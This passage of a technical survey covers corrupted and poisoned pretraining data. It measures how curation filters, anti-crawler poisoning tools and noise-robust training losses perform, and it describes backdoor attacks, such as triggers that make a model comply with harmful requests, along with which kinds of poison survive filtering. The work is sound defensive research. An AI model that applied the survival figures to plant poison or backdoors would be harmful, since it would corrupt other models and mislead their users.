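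Random replacement is a good way to measure how much a model loses when clean text is missing, how well it recognises garbage, and whether noise makes training unstable. It also gives a reasonable idea of how well a model can still learn the truth when the errors in its data don't agree with one another. The table applies this to the kinds of corruption in this section.

| Corruption | Is random replacement a good stand-in? | Main reason |
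|---|---|---|
| Accidental gibberish | Yes | It is nearly the same thing |
| Random flips among many labels | Mostly | The errors scatter, but the inputs stay clean |
| Random flips between two labels | No | Every error supports the same wrong label |
| Answers matched to the wrong questions | Partly | The errors scatter, but the text is fluent |
| Reordered words or steps | No | The tokens are genuine, and the order can teach a habit |
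| One falsehood in many documents | No | The errors add up |

Automatic replacement can introduce consistent errors as well as random ones, with little effort and without anyone having to write convincing falsehoods. Krestnikov built two corrupted versions of 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. In one, a program replaced each name with a random name of the same type. In the other, it used a fixed list, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo".

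An experimenter could apply each method to a growing share of the paragraphs that mention a certain name, then record the model's loss and the name it gives the highest probability. If that probability depends on how often each name appears, the fixed list should change the most probable name once it affects about half of those paragraphs. Random names should need a much larger share.

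## Which data-curation checks catch corrupted samples?

Standard curation checks remove most fully random documents, often miss documents with a few wrong words, and rarely catch fluent falsehoods. They measure properties such as language, format, repetition and style, and a false statement can be normal in all of these. About two thirds of the code from one deployed poisoning tool was defective, but a public pipeline kept 93.6% of the tool's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code.

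A curation pipeline is a sequence of filters that turns raw crawled text into a training set. The raw text often comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Anti-AI in the Wild*, 2026) rebuilt four published pipelines (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-Baseline for text, and StarCoder2 for code) and tested them on the output of three tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training.

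One of these tools, Poison Fountain, returns fluent text and code with deliberate errors. The other two, Nepenthes and Iocaine, are traps that keep crawlers busy with endless generated pages. Nepenthes picks each word according to the words just before it, so short phrases make sense but paragraphs don't. Iocaine's pages contain strings of words, titles and links, but no article.

Three invented documents help to show what each check can catch:

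- **Random:** 400 tokens drawn uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary. Iocaine's word strings are the closest real example.
- **Damaged:** an ordinary page of 400 tokens, 20 of which (5%) have been replaced at random.
- **False:** a fluent cooking page that says water boils at 60 °C at sea level. Poison Fountain's text is the closest real example.

The table gives the result to expect from each check, based on what it computes.

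| Check | Random document | Damaged document | False document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification | Probably removed | Kept | Kept |
| Format rules | Usually removed | Kept, perhaps without a line or two | Kept |
| Deduplication | Kept | Kept | Kept, unless it is a near-copy |
| Perplexity filter | Removed | Usually kept | Kept |
| Learned quality classifier | Usually removed | Uncertain | Depends on style and subject |

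### Language and format

Most pipelines identify the language early, with a small classifier such as fastText, which uses words and letter sequences to give each language a probability. The pipeline tested in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Graf and colleagues, keeps pages with an English probability above 0.65. In the DCLM pipeline, this check removed 93.9% of Iocaine's pages but kept 99.6% of those from Nepenthes. The damaged document should pass too, since 95% of its words are intact.

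The next checks are format rules, such as the Gopher rules, which DeepMind wrote for its language model of that name. They check a page's length, its share of symbols and whether most of its words contain a letter. They also remove pages with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases. Mohri and colleagues describe a related rule that requires at least two occurrences of common English words from a list of eight, including "the", "of" and "with".

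The common-word rule catches most short random documents but misses most long ones. Suppose each of the eight words matches four tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, such as versions with and without a capital letter. A random document of 400 tokens would then contain 0.25 of these words on average and have less than a 3% chance of containing at least two, the number needed to pass. A random document of 10,000 tokens would contain about six and pass about 99% of the time.

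The damaged document keeps most of its common words, so it passes the check for them. C4 also deletes any line that doesn't end in a full stop or similar mark. At a 5% replacement rate, about one line in 20 loses its final punctuation mark, so C4 would delete that line and leave the wrong words in the other 19. The false document breaks none of these rules.

StarCoder2's similar rules for code remove near-copies, automatically generated files, files with very long lines and files with too few letters and digits. None of these rules involves running the code to check whether it works.

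### How deduplication can keep the wrong copy

Deduplication removes pages that are nearly identical to others. The usual method, MinHash, estimates what fraction of all the short word sequences in two pages appear in both. Random documents share almost none, so deduplication keeps them unless someone publishes the same one repeatedly.

If 5% of a page's words are replaced, a five-word sequence stays intact with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. The overlap with the clean original is then 0.77/(2 − 0.77), or about 63%. A filter that removes pages with more than 75% overlap would keep both versions.

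A subtler change can be worse, because the filter may discard the original page and keep the corrupted copy. Changing one word in the middle of a 300-word page alters five of its 296 five-word sequences, so the two versions still overlap by about 97% and the filter keeps only one.

Deduplication works against traps that reuse their text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 179 archived pages from a blogger's trap, but only 55 were distinct. Among 525 archived pages from Poison Fountain and Nepenthes, which generate new text for each request or address, only 16 were duplicates.

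### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter runs a language model over each document and removes those with a score above a cutoff. This is the most reliable of the checks for catching a fully random document. If every one of V tokens is equally likely to come next, the expected loss of a model that gives token w the probability p(w) is

−(1/V) Σ ln p(w) ≥ ln V

The two sides are equal only if the model also gives every token the same probability. The perplexity of uniform noise is therefore at least V on average, or about 50,000 for GPT-2. The clean model that Yuan and colleagues tested had a loss of 13.6 nats on short random stretches, a perplexity of about 800,000.

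This limit assumes that the filter splits the text into the same tokens that the experimenter drew. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) note in *Winter Soldier* that turning random tokens into text and back often produces different tokens. The exact limit may not hold in that case, but the score should still be far above that of ordinary text.

The damaged document is much harder to catch. Suppose the original has a perplexity of about 20. Replacing 5% of its tokens at random raises this to at least about 30, as in the earlier example of a corrupted validation set. If the replaced tokens averaged a loss of 17.4 nats, as they did for Yuan and colleagues' model, perplexity would be about 41, and the damaged contexts would raise it somewhat further.

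Real text often scores this high. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports a mean perplexity of 29.0 for clean documents under Llama-2-7B, with a standard deviation of 101.1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured a median of 42 on FineWeb with a smaller model. Scores from different models aren't directly comparable, but a cutoff low enough to catch the damaged document would remove a lot of good text.

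Developers therefore tend to use higher cutoffs. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025), which concerns poisoned documents in search collections, uses a perplexity cutoff of 200 with GPT-2 because texts from a token-swapping attack had scored above 1,000. At 17.4 nats per random token, a page with an initial perplexity of 20 would reach 200 only when about 16% of its tokens were random, or slightly fewer because random tokens also make the tokens after them harder to predict.

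Checking parts of a document separately can help. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes a filter that splits a text into two chunks and flags it if the difference between their perplexities is unusual for clean documents. This would suit a page that turns into gibberish halfway through, but it would probably miss scattered noise, which raises both perplexities by about the same amount.

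Curators can also check single tokens. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that flags rare tokens with a log-probability at least 2 nats below uniform guessing. The team used it on the output of a language model that sometimes produced bursts of random tokens while reasoning. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the threshold would be a loss of 12.8 nats. The average random replacement has a loss well above that, so several flagged tokens on one page could reveal 5% noise that the page's average loss hides. The test's error rate could be quite different on web pages, though, because they contain many rare names and codes.

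### A test on gibberish poison

Bouaziz and colleagues tested two filters on poisoned samples that look like gibberish, with optimised sequences of fragments, repeated words and odd punctuation. The samples teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt without putting the pair in the training data. An Nvidia quality classifier rated every poisoned sample as low quality (Appendix E).

They also report a perplexity of 8.6 ± 1.3 for the samples, with a minimum of 6.2, and conclude that a perplexity filter could remove them. These figures are probably losses in nats, because perplexities that low would mean the gibberish was more predictable than most ordinary English, and a filter for high perplexity would miss all of it. If they are losses, the typical perplexity is about 5,400 and the minimum about 490, both high enough to support the conclusion.

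Neither test includes clean text for comparison. A classifier that rates all the poisoned samples as low quality is much less useful if it also rates half of all good pages as low quality. The samples were also much closer to the random document than to the damaged one.

### When fluent errors look better than real text

Perplexity filters do not help catch the false document. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, so ranking by perplexity would put it ahead of real web text. The poisoned text still had lower perplexity than FineWeb when Zhang, Jiang and colleagues repeated the measurement with two larger models.

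The same team found that HTML tags can distort perplexity scores. The tags are very predictable, so they lower the average perplexity of a page of nonsense. With the tags included, 68.1% of the pages from a Nepenthes generator trained on books passed the perplexity filter, compared with only 1.2% without them. A developer should therefore measure perplexity after extracting the main text.

None of the four rebuilt pipelines includes a perplexity filter, so developers who rely on them have to catch random text in other ways.

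### Learned quality classifiers

A classifier trained on examples gives each page a quality score. For FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb limited to educational pages, the developers asked a large language model to rate pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate those ratings, and usually kept pages that scored at least 3. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reports that the small model has 110 million parameters and a window of 512 tokens. If a pipeline scores only the first window of a page, an encoding error after that window doesn't affect the score.

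DCLM's classifier makes a simpler judgment between good and bad text. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), its developers trained it with instructions and answers as good examples and raw web text as bad ones. It is a fastText model, which is fast enough to run on an entire web crawl.

These classifiers work mostly by rejecting bad text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that they favour pages far from most of the low-quality examples, which are not necessarily those closest to the high-quality ones. This should help them reject ordinary garbage, but unusual garbage may also be far from the low-quality examples. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran DCLM's classifier directly on Iocaine's output, 89.7% of it scored above the threshold for keeping it. In the full pipeline, earlier checks removed all of that output before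 it reached the classifier.

The same classifier rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above the threshold, but only 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave Poison Fountain's text an average score of 1.21, slightly above FineWeb's 1.14. Both averages are far below the cutoff of 3, so most pages of either kind would fail. Poison Fountain's text may score higher because much of it is written like technical documentation.

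Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that FineWeb-Edu's scores also depend on a page's style and subject, with science among the highest-scoring of 26 subjects. Some of the error comes from the language model's original ratings. On 100 documents chosen mostly for their unstable scores, human raters' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's.

### Survival through whole pipelines

The survival rate of corrupted text means little without the rate for comparable clean text. A filter that removes 90% of both corrupted and clean documents leaves the dataset's corrupted share unchanged. The table gives the share of documents that survived each text pipeline in Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' tests.

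| Source | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Raw crawl, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw crawl, English only | 33.2% | 46.8% | Not given |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text survives FineWeb and C4 more often than the raw crawl does, largely because most of the raw crawl isn't in English. The English-only row is a fairer comparison. Against it, Poison Fountain's text does much worse under FineWeb but still slightly better under C4. If a share η of documents is corrupted before filtering, and the survival rates are s₁ for corrupted documents and s₀ for clean ones, the corrupted share afterwards is

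ηs₁ / [ηs₁ + (1 − η)s₀]

If 1% of the English pages come from Nepenthes, FineWeb's filters reduce that share to 0.2%. If the 1% comes from Poison Fountain instead, FineWeb's filters reduce it to 0.4%, but C4's filters raise it slightly, to 1.1%. C4's filters remove about half of the poisoned pages, but they remove a slightly larger fraction of the other pages.

StarCoder2's filters barely reduce the share of poisoned code. They kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of raw code from GitHub, so a 1% share of poisoned code would fall only to 0.985%. Three annotators found defects, such as misused functions or reversed logic, in 66.5% of a sample of 164 code documents. Of the sampled documents that the filters kept, 65.2% were defective.

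Simple automatic tests of the code would not have done much better. Almost all of the code (99.7%) was syntactically valid, and it had fewer unresolvable imports than The Stack, a collection of real code. It also used nonexistent functions from Python's standard library about as rarely as real code does. StarCoder2's data comes from code repositories, so the poisoned code could reach this pipeline only if someone uploaded it to one.

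The team also tested three published attacks, comparing each poisoned document with its clean original. The survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and poisoned documents sometimes survived more often. One attack, labelled SUDO, is Rando and Tramèr's attack on preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers used to train assistants. It teaches a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present, so the poison replaces short refusals with fluent answers. It is unrelated to the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues, and its survival doesn't show how well filters catch random tokens.

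In another of the three sets, the trigger was a rare word in film reviews. A perplexity filter made the poisoned reviews 3.4 percentage points less likely to survive. The three text pipelines have no such filter, and the trigger did not affect survival there.

### False claims in web comments

Graf and colleagues studied a different route, in which someone adds false claims to the comments on other people's web pages. They simulated this on archived pages rather than live sites. Comments appeared on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction. The pages then went through three groups of filters.

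| Stage | Share of pages that survived it |
|---|---|
| Format rules | 28.8% |
| English filters | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All three together | 5.5% |

Deduplication removed no further pages. Multiplying the 5.5% by the shares for comments and extraction gives an overall inclusion rate of about 0.13%, so someone would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a dataset.

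The low survival rate reflects the pages more than the poison. Pages with their original comments survived the filters 7.2% of the time, and the team did not consider the difference from poisoned pages significant. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, and the filters evaluate whole pages, so a few false sentences on an acceptable page barely affect the result. People can also tailor text to public filters, although repeated revision did not significantly improve survival in Graf and colleagues' simulation.

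### Rewriting removes gibberish and keeps claims

Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects several kinds of poison by using GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase documents that had already passed the filters.

| Poison | Documents in which it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
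| Repeated instructions after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting is therefore very effective against gibberish but much less effective against fluent claims. The harmful answers remained in 70.0% of documents, but usually without the trigger.

The team did not test scattered wrong words. A rewriting model could probably repair some of them, but it would have to guess the others. In "The ferry copper the harbour at window", it might restore "leaves" from the context, but it could not tell from the sentence that the last word was "noon". If it guesses "midnight", it replaces an obvious error with a fluent but false statement, which later checks are less likely to catch.

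### Poison already in public datasets

Poison Fountain became widely known in January 2026. Its makers ask website owners to pass its output to AI crawlers, and write on its website that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*).

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues looked for the output of such tools in Common Crawl. From January to June 2026, the archive stored 564 distinct documents from Poison Fountain, Nepenthes and the blogger's trap. Nepenthes accounted for 495 of them and Poison Fountain for only 14. The tools' own developers ran all three sites, so the count doesn't measure how widely other website owners have adopted the tools.

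The team also searched FineWeb itself and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents from two 2025 crawls. The page contains phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch", yet FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. The crawl that included this page had captured 34 Nepenthes pages, and the team's rebuilt pipeline kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages, so about one would be expected to get through.

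A single nonsense page in such a large dataset will not noticeably harm a model, but its presence confirms that the rebuilt pipeline gives realistic survival rates. FineWeb's crawls ended before Poison Fountain launched, so the absence of Poison Fountain text from the dataset is not evidence that the filters catch it.

### How many documents should a person read?

Developers can also read a random sample themselves. If a share p of documents is corrupted, a sample of n contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n must be at least

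ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Corrupted share | Documents to read |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A team could read 299 documents in a few days. If they find no corruption, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the dataset is corrupted, provided they would recognise every corrupted document they read. If they would notice only half of them, they need to read 598 documents for the same confidence. Gibberish is obvious, and most people would spot "copper" in the ferry sentence, but noticing a wrong drug dose takes expertise.

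Spot checks are very unlikely to catch very rare poison. The 250 backdoor documents in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. If they made up the same share of documents, a reader would have to read about 1.9 million randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of seeing one.

Sampling each source separately is much more efficient when corruption is concentrated. If a small website supplies 0.01% of a dataset and 10% of its pages are corrupted, finding the corruption would take a random sample of nearly 300,000 documents from the whole dataset, but only 29 pages from that website. It is also best to sample after the last filter, because the model will learn from that text, and to read some of the rejected documents.

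### The cost of removing good text

The rejected documents matter because filters remove a lot of good text. Mohri and colleagues measured how much of a raw crawl different filters kept.

| Filter | Text kept |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% |
| Repetition rules | 45.3% |
| Common-word rule | 50.4% |
| All RefinedWeb rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% |

The first three rows show each filter on its own. RefinedWeb combines them with similar rules, and DCLM-Baseline adds deduplication and a learned classifier.

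FineWeb's pipeline kept only 0.3% of the real technical documentation that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested, but 1.6% of Poison Fountain's imitation of it. In both cases, the main cause of removal was the Gopher rule that most words must contain a letter, which technical pages often break. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites evidence that learned classifiers can also remove good text written in dialect or colloquial language.

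False positives are an even bigger problem when corruption is rare. Suppose that 0.1% of documents are corrupted and that a check catches all of them but also removes 2.5% of clean documents. Only about one in 26 of the removed documents is corrupted. The developer might accept losing the clean documents if text is plentiful, but not for a small collection of medical articles.

Mohri and colleagues argue that with enough computation, it is better not to filter training data at all. In their tests on 670 million tokens of raw web text, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions. For a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that unfiltered training would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to beat filtered training. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training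 runs, so filtering still makes sense for now. Their results are also based on average loss, which can hide the harm from a repeated falsehood.

### Checking sources and facts

Since a false document can look normal, developers need evidence from outside its text. One option is to block known sources of poisoned data. Reddit users had disclosed all three sources that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found in Common Crawl, so a developer who followed those discussions could have blocked the sources without analysing any pages. However, a blocklist would miss a new website that passes on the same material.

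Searching for known false sentences doesn't work well either. Poison Fountain generates new output for each request, and each defect the annotators confirmed appeared only once in 2,000 collected documents. The phrases that recurred were mostly genuine names, code and licence text. The team also tried to detect invented names in code by checking names against a list from real code, but this method wrongly flagged 61.5% of genuine names.

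Graf and colleagues suggest separating web comments from the main text and either removing them or filtering them more strictly. They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to find new comments. They have not tested how well these measures work or how much useful discussion they would remove.

Checking facts directly is harder. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as their human annotators. Agreement between each model and the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among the human annotators was 0.92 on a similar scale. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 64.6% of documents as defective, close to the annotators' 68.0%, but it often flagged the wrong ones. The models were worst at finding errors that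 required reading the whole document, such as broken logic.

Fact checks may be more useful for whole topics than for single pages. Mohri and colleagues matched web pages to exam questions in four subjects and asked GPT5-mini whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. They found an average of 2.03 supporting pages and 0.14 contradicting pages for astronomy, and 2.80 and 0.23 for medical genetics. These results suggest that errors on such topics were fairly rare in their crawl, which predates 2023, but they provide little evidence about topics that someone has deliberately targeted since then.

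A developer could use the same method to monitor important facts, such as drug doses, from one crawl to the next. As the ferry example showed, a falsehood becomes dangerous when it outnumbers the truth on its own topic, even if it makes up a tiny part of the dataset. If the number of pages giving the same wrong answer rose suddenly, the developer would have reason to check where they came from. For code, the developer can run the programs against tests, which would reveal many of the logic errors that StarCoder2's format rules miss.

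## What can training do about corruption that filters miss?

Training methods can reduce the harm from random tokens, mostly by ignoring target tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. This can also exclude rare but correct words, which may have similarly low probabilities. The methods do much less against fluent errors, and none of those below stops a model from learning a false claim that appears more often in the training data than the true one.

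### Why log loss is sensitive to wrong targets

The usual training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the target token. It grows without limit as p approaches zero, and reaches 13.8 nats when p is one in a million. If 5% of tokens are random and have a loss of 17.4 nats, while the rest have a loss of 4.0, the random tokens account for almost a fifth of the total loss.

In *Error Norm Truncation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain the problem through the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each change to the parameters. For one token, the gradient of the loss is −∇p/p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the target token. In a language model, ∇p shrinks along with p, which largely cancels the effect of dividing by a tiny p. The gradient with respect to the target token's score has magnitude 1 − p, which never exceeds 1.

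This push is a problem because it is much stronger than the push from correct tokens that the model already predicts well. A wrong token with a probability near zero pushes with a strength of almost 1, while a correct token with a probability of 0.9 pushes with a strength of only 0.1, so it takes about ten such correct tokens to match one wrong one.

### Losses with an upper limit

One remedy is to limit how much a single token can cost. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, study the family of losses

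f(p) = (1 − p^α)/α

The loss (1 − p^α)/α, where p is the probability the model gives the target token, approaches the ordinary log loss as α approaches zero. At α = 1 it is 1 − p, so the loss on any token is at most 1. The gradient on the target's logit has magnitude p^α(1 − p). At α = 1, this is about one millionth for a token with a probability of one in a million, so random tokens have almost no effect as targets.

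The drawback is that the model no longer learns to match the frequencies in its training data. If a token has frequency q in some context and α is below 1, the best prediction gives it a probability proportional to q^(1/(1 − α)). This is the same as training normally and then sampling at temperature 1 − α. At α = 1, the best prediction gives all the probability to the most common token.

Such a loss suppresses scattered errors but strengthens a falsehood that is already in the majority. In the earlier ferry example, with 250 false statements and 200 true ones, the probability of the false answer, "nine", would rise from 56% under log loss to 61% at α = 0.5 and 100% at α = 1.

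Li, Qiu and colleagues compared these losses in fine-tuning. They also tested a log loss that skips every target whose probability is below 0.2. The table shows average scores.

| Model and task | Log loss | Log loss, skipping p below 0.2 | Loss of 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 22.7% | 38.2% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 6.5% | 10.3% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 47.2% | Not tested | 45.9% |
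| Qwen2.5-7B, text-art puzzles | 35.2% | Not tested | 0.0% |

The results depend on the model's prior knowledge. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the mathematics targets an average probability of 0.81. The typical probability was about 0.5 for medical targets and about 0.01 for puzzles made of letters drawn in keyboard characters. When nearly every target is unlikely, the 1 − p loss provides almost no training signal.

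This also rules out the method at the start of pretraining, when every token has a probability of about 1 in 50,000. Li, Qiu and colleagues suggest using it late in pretraining instead, but haven't tested this. They also added no errors to the mathematics data, so the large gains don't show how much corruption the method can withstand.

### Dropping the worst examples

Loss truncation, which Kang and Hashimoto introduced in 2020, sets a hard cutoff. The developer trains the model normally for a while, then ranks training sentences by loss and ignores a fixed fraction with the highest loss. The initial training is necessary because an untrained model has a high loss on everything. The developer has to guess the fraction unless they know how much of the data is corrupted.

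A high loss can also mean that many continuations were reasonable and the text happened to contain a rare one. Error norm truncation therefore looks at the whole predicted distribution. For a target y, it computes the distance between the prediction and a distribution that gives y a probability of 1:

e = √[(1 − p(y))² + Σ p(w)²], summing over all tokens w other than y

The value e ranges from 0 to √2 (about 1.41). Training ignores a token if its value is above a cutoff or among a fixed share of the highest values.

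Suppose a text reads "Once upon a copper", and the model gives "time" a probability of 0.99 and "copper" 0.001. Another text names a ferry Xanthippe. The model also gives that name a probability of 0.001, but spreads the rest evenly over 999 other names. Both tokens have a loss of 6.9 nats, so loss truncation can't distinguish them. Their error norms are 1.41 and 1.00, so a cutoff of 1.2 drops "copper" and keeps "Xanthippe".

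But the method works only where the model is confident. Many words could follow "The ferry", so in "The ferry copper the harbour" the error norm of "copper" is also close to 1. With a cutoff of 1.2, training ignores a very unlikely token only if the model concentrated its probability on very few other words, for example by giving one of them at least 67%. Training can also ignore a true statement that contradicts a common error, because the model may be just as confident in the error.

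Li, Xu and colleagues tested the method on English-to-French translation with one million clean sentence pairs. They added pairs in which the "translation" was either a copy of the English sentence or a French sentence with its words shuffled. Noise amounts are percentages of the clean data, so 50% added noise makes up a third of the final dataset. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

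| Added noise and training method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied English, ordinary training | 36.5 | 34.9 | 33.2 | 30.6 | 31.0 | 28.6 |
| Copied English, loss truncation | 36.5 | 33.2 | 32.5 | 31.5 | 31.4 | 29.4 |
| Copied English, error norm truncation | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 33.1 | 32.4 |
| Shuffled French, ordinary training | 36.5 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 36.2 | 35.8 | 35.5 |
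| Shuffled French, error norm truncation | 36.7 | 36.3 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 36.5 | 36.4 |

At 50% copied text, error norm truncation recovered almost half of the lost quality. But at 10%, both truncation methods did worse than ordinary training. Copying did far more harm than shuffling, probably because the model learns the same simple rule from every copied pair.

Error norm truncation also lowered the validation perplexity of GPT-2-large trained on Wikipedia text without added noise, from 25.9 to 24.3, a fall of 0.06 nats. The model went through the text five times, so some of this gain may come from less overfitting. The method needs little extra computation because the model already produces the whole distribution at each step.

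An error-norm cutoff can't show which of two common answers is correct. In the departure-time example, a model that matches the answer frequencies has an error norm of 0.63 on "nine" and 0.79 on "noon". Both are far below the cutoff of 1.2, so both stay, and a lower cutoff would drop "noon", the true answer, first.

### Choosing tokens with a second model

More recent methods compare the model being trained with a reference model trained on a smaller, trusted dataset. According to *ssToken* (2025), the 2024 method RHO-1 computes each token's excess loss, which is the loss of the model being trained minus the reference model's loss. It then trains only on a fixed share of tokens, those with the highest excess loss.

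A token's excess loss is its loss under the model being trained minus its loss under a reference model. A random token has a high loss under both models, so its excess loss is close to zero and training skips it. A token with a loss of 6 nats under the model being trained and 2 under the reference has an excess loss of 4, which suggests that the model can still learn to predict it.

*MuCPT* (2025), on a language model for music, uses a softer version that reduces a token's weight when the reference model's loss is high. Neither approach distinguishes an error from a fact missing from the trusted data. If the reference model was never trained on text about a ferry named Xanthippe, it assigns the name as low a probability as many wrong words.

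Choosing the cutoff is also difficult. *Forgetting* (2025) splits fine-tuning tokens into positive and negative groups using a quality score based on how much the model's confidence improved. It got its best results when it treated 70% to 80% of tokens as positive. Treating every token with a score below zero as negative made performance worse, so a low score is not reliable evidence that a token is harmful.

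All these methods require a trusted dataset and a second model to score the training text. The extra computation is modest when the second model is small or the developer only needs to fine-tune, but it grows with the amount of text.

### Wrong tokens still damage the context

A wrong token stays in the context of later predictions even when training ignores its loss. Yuan and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving the training program the exact positions of plausible wrong words, which a real developer wouldn't have.

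Removing the loss at positions labeled unreliable made the damage 13% worse in GPT-2 and left it almost unchanged in SmolLM2, another small language model. Training with the same labels, but with the loss kept at every position and a learned marker added to the input at each unreliable word, removed 39% of the damage in GPT-2 and 41% in SmolLM2.

Random tokens do most of their harm as targets, so removing their loss should work better, but the team tested these two remedies only on plausible words. Plausible words are also harder to find, because their average loss under a clean model was 6.6 nats, much closer to that of the original words than to that of random ones.

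Text written by a language model is an extreme case of corruption that filters miss. Yuan and colleagues replaced stretches of 32 tokens with a model's most probable continuation, then returned to the original human text. The generated tokens had an average loss of 1.2 nats, compared with 13.6 for random tokens, but they raised the loss on the next human token by more (9.6 nats versus 6.4). A method that drops high-loss tokens would therefore keep the generated text, even though it is more misleading as context than random tokens.

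### A first stage on artificial sequences

Guo and colleagues prepare the model before it encounters any noise. They call the method pre-pre-training. It uses recurrent neural networks, which read one token at a time and carry a hidden state forward. The team created 1,000 small networks with random parameters and never trained them. Each one generates tokens according to

hₜ = A e(xₜ₋₁) + W hₜ₋₁ + b

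next-token probabilities = softmax(C hₜ + d)

Here xₜ₋₁ is the previous token, e turns it into a vector, hₜ is the hidden state, and A, W, C, b and d are the network's fixed parameters. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The resulting sequences look like gibberish, but each token depends slightly on those before it.

The 160-million-parameter language model trains on these sequences for 500 steps, and the one-billion-parameter model trains on them for 1,000 steps (about 65 million tokens). Both then train on ordinary web text in which random tokens replace some whole sequences. The table gives the smaller model's clean validation loss after 10,000 steps on this noisy text. The middle column is a control in which the first stage used ordinary clean text.

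| Random sequences | No first stage | First stage on clean text | First stage on artificial sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.613 | 3.603 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.635 | 3.628 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.703 | 3.681 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.786 | 3.761 |

Training on artificial sequences first gave the lowest loss at every noise level, including 0%. The rise in loss from 0% to 50% noise is a better measure of resistance to noise, and it was 0.191 nats without this first stage and 0.158 with it. After 20,000 steps, the rises were 0.150 and 0.140, and the rises from 0% to 10% noise were equal. Most of the benefit in the longer runs therefore comes from faster learning in general.

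The larger model gained more. Its final loss fell by 0.10 to 0.15 nats at noise levels from 0% to 15%. At 15%, it reached the ordinary model's final loss with 49% less web text, or about 45% fewer training steps if the first stage is included. But these runs used only about 1.6 billion tokens of web text, fewer than two per parameter. The saving could be much smaller in a full training run, since the smaller model's advantage at 50% noise shrank from 0.057 to 0.031 nats when it trained for twice as long.

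Guo and colleagues tried several other first stages to find out what matters. Purely random tokens and nested brackets, an artificial language from earlier research, both helped much less than the artificial sequences. Sequences that copied the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples in the artificial data, but not its longer patterns, improved the loss by at most 0.014 nats, compared with 0.026 to 0.052 for the original sequences. Using only one or ten networks also gave little benefit. These controls suggest that the model gains from varied, long-range patterns.

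The starting values given in the paper don't fit this explanation. With those values, the scores from each network would differ by only about 0.01, so every token would be almost equally likely to come next, and a language model could learn very little from such sequences. The code may use larger values than the paper describes, and anyone repeating the experiment should check this first.

The team also measured the share of corrupted tokens' attention that went to earlier corrupted tokens. At the start of training on web text, this share was higher in models that had been through the first stage than in ordinary models. Within 2,000 steps it fell below the share in ordinary models, which kept rising. The difference was largest in layers 8 to 11. The first stage evidently changes how a model learns from noisy text, rather than teaching it to ignore noise straight away. The measurements don't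 prove that the change in attention causes the lower loss.

The method adds little training time. On one graphics card, the first stage took about 50 minutes for the larger model, compared with 22 hours for the main training. The method also lowered the loss on naturally messy web pages, such as directories and adverts. However, it does not favour true statements over false ones, and a model that learns faster may also learn a repeated falsehood faster.

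### Repairing a classifier afterwards

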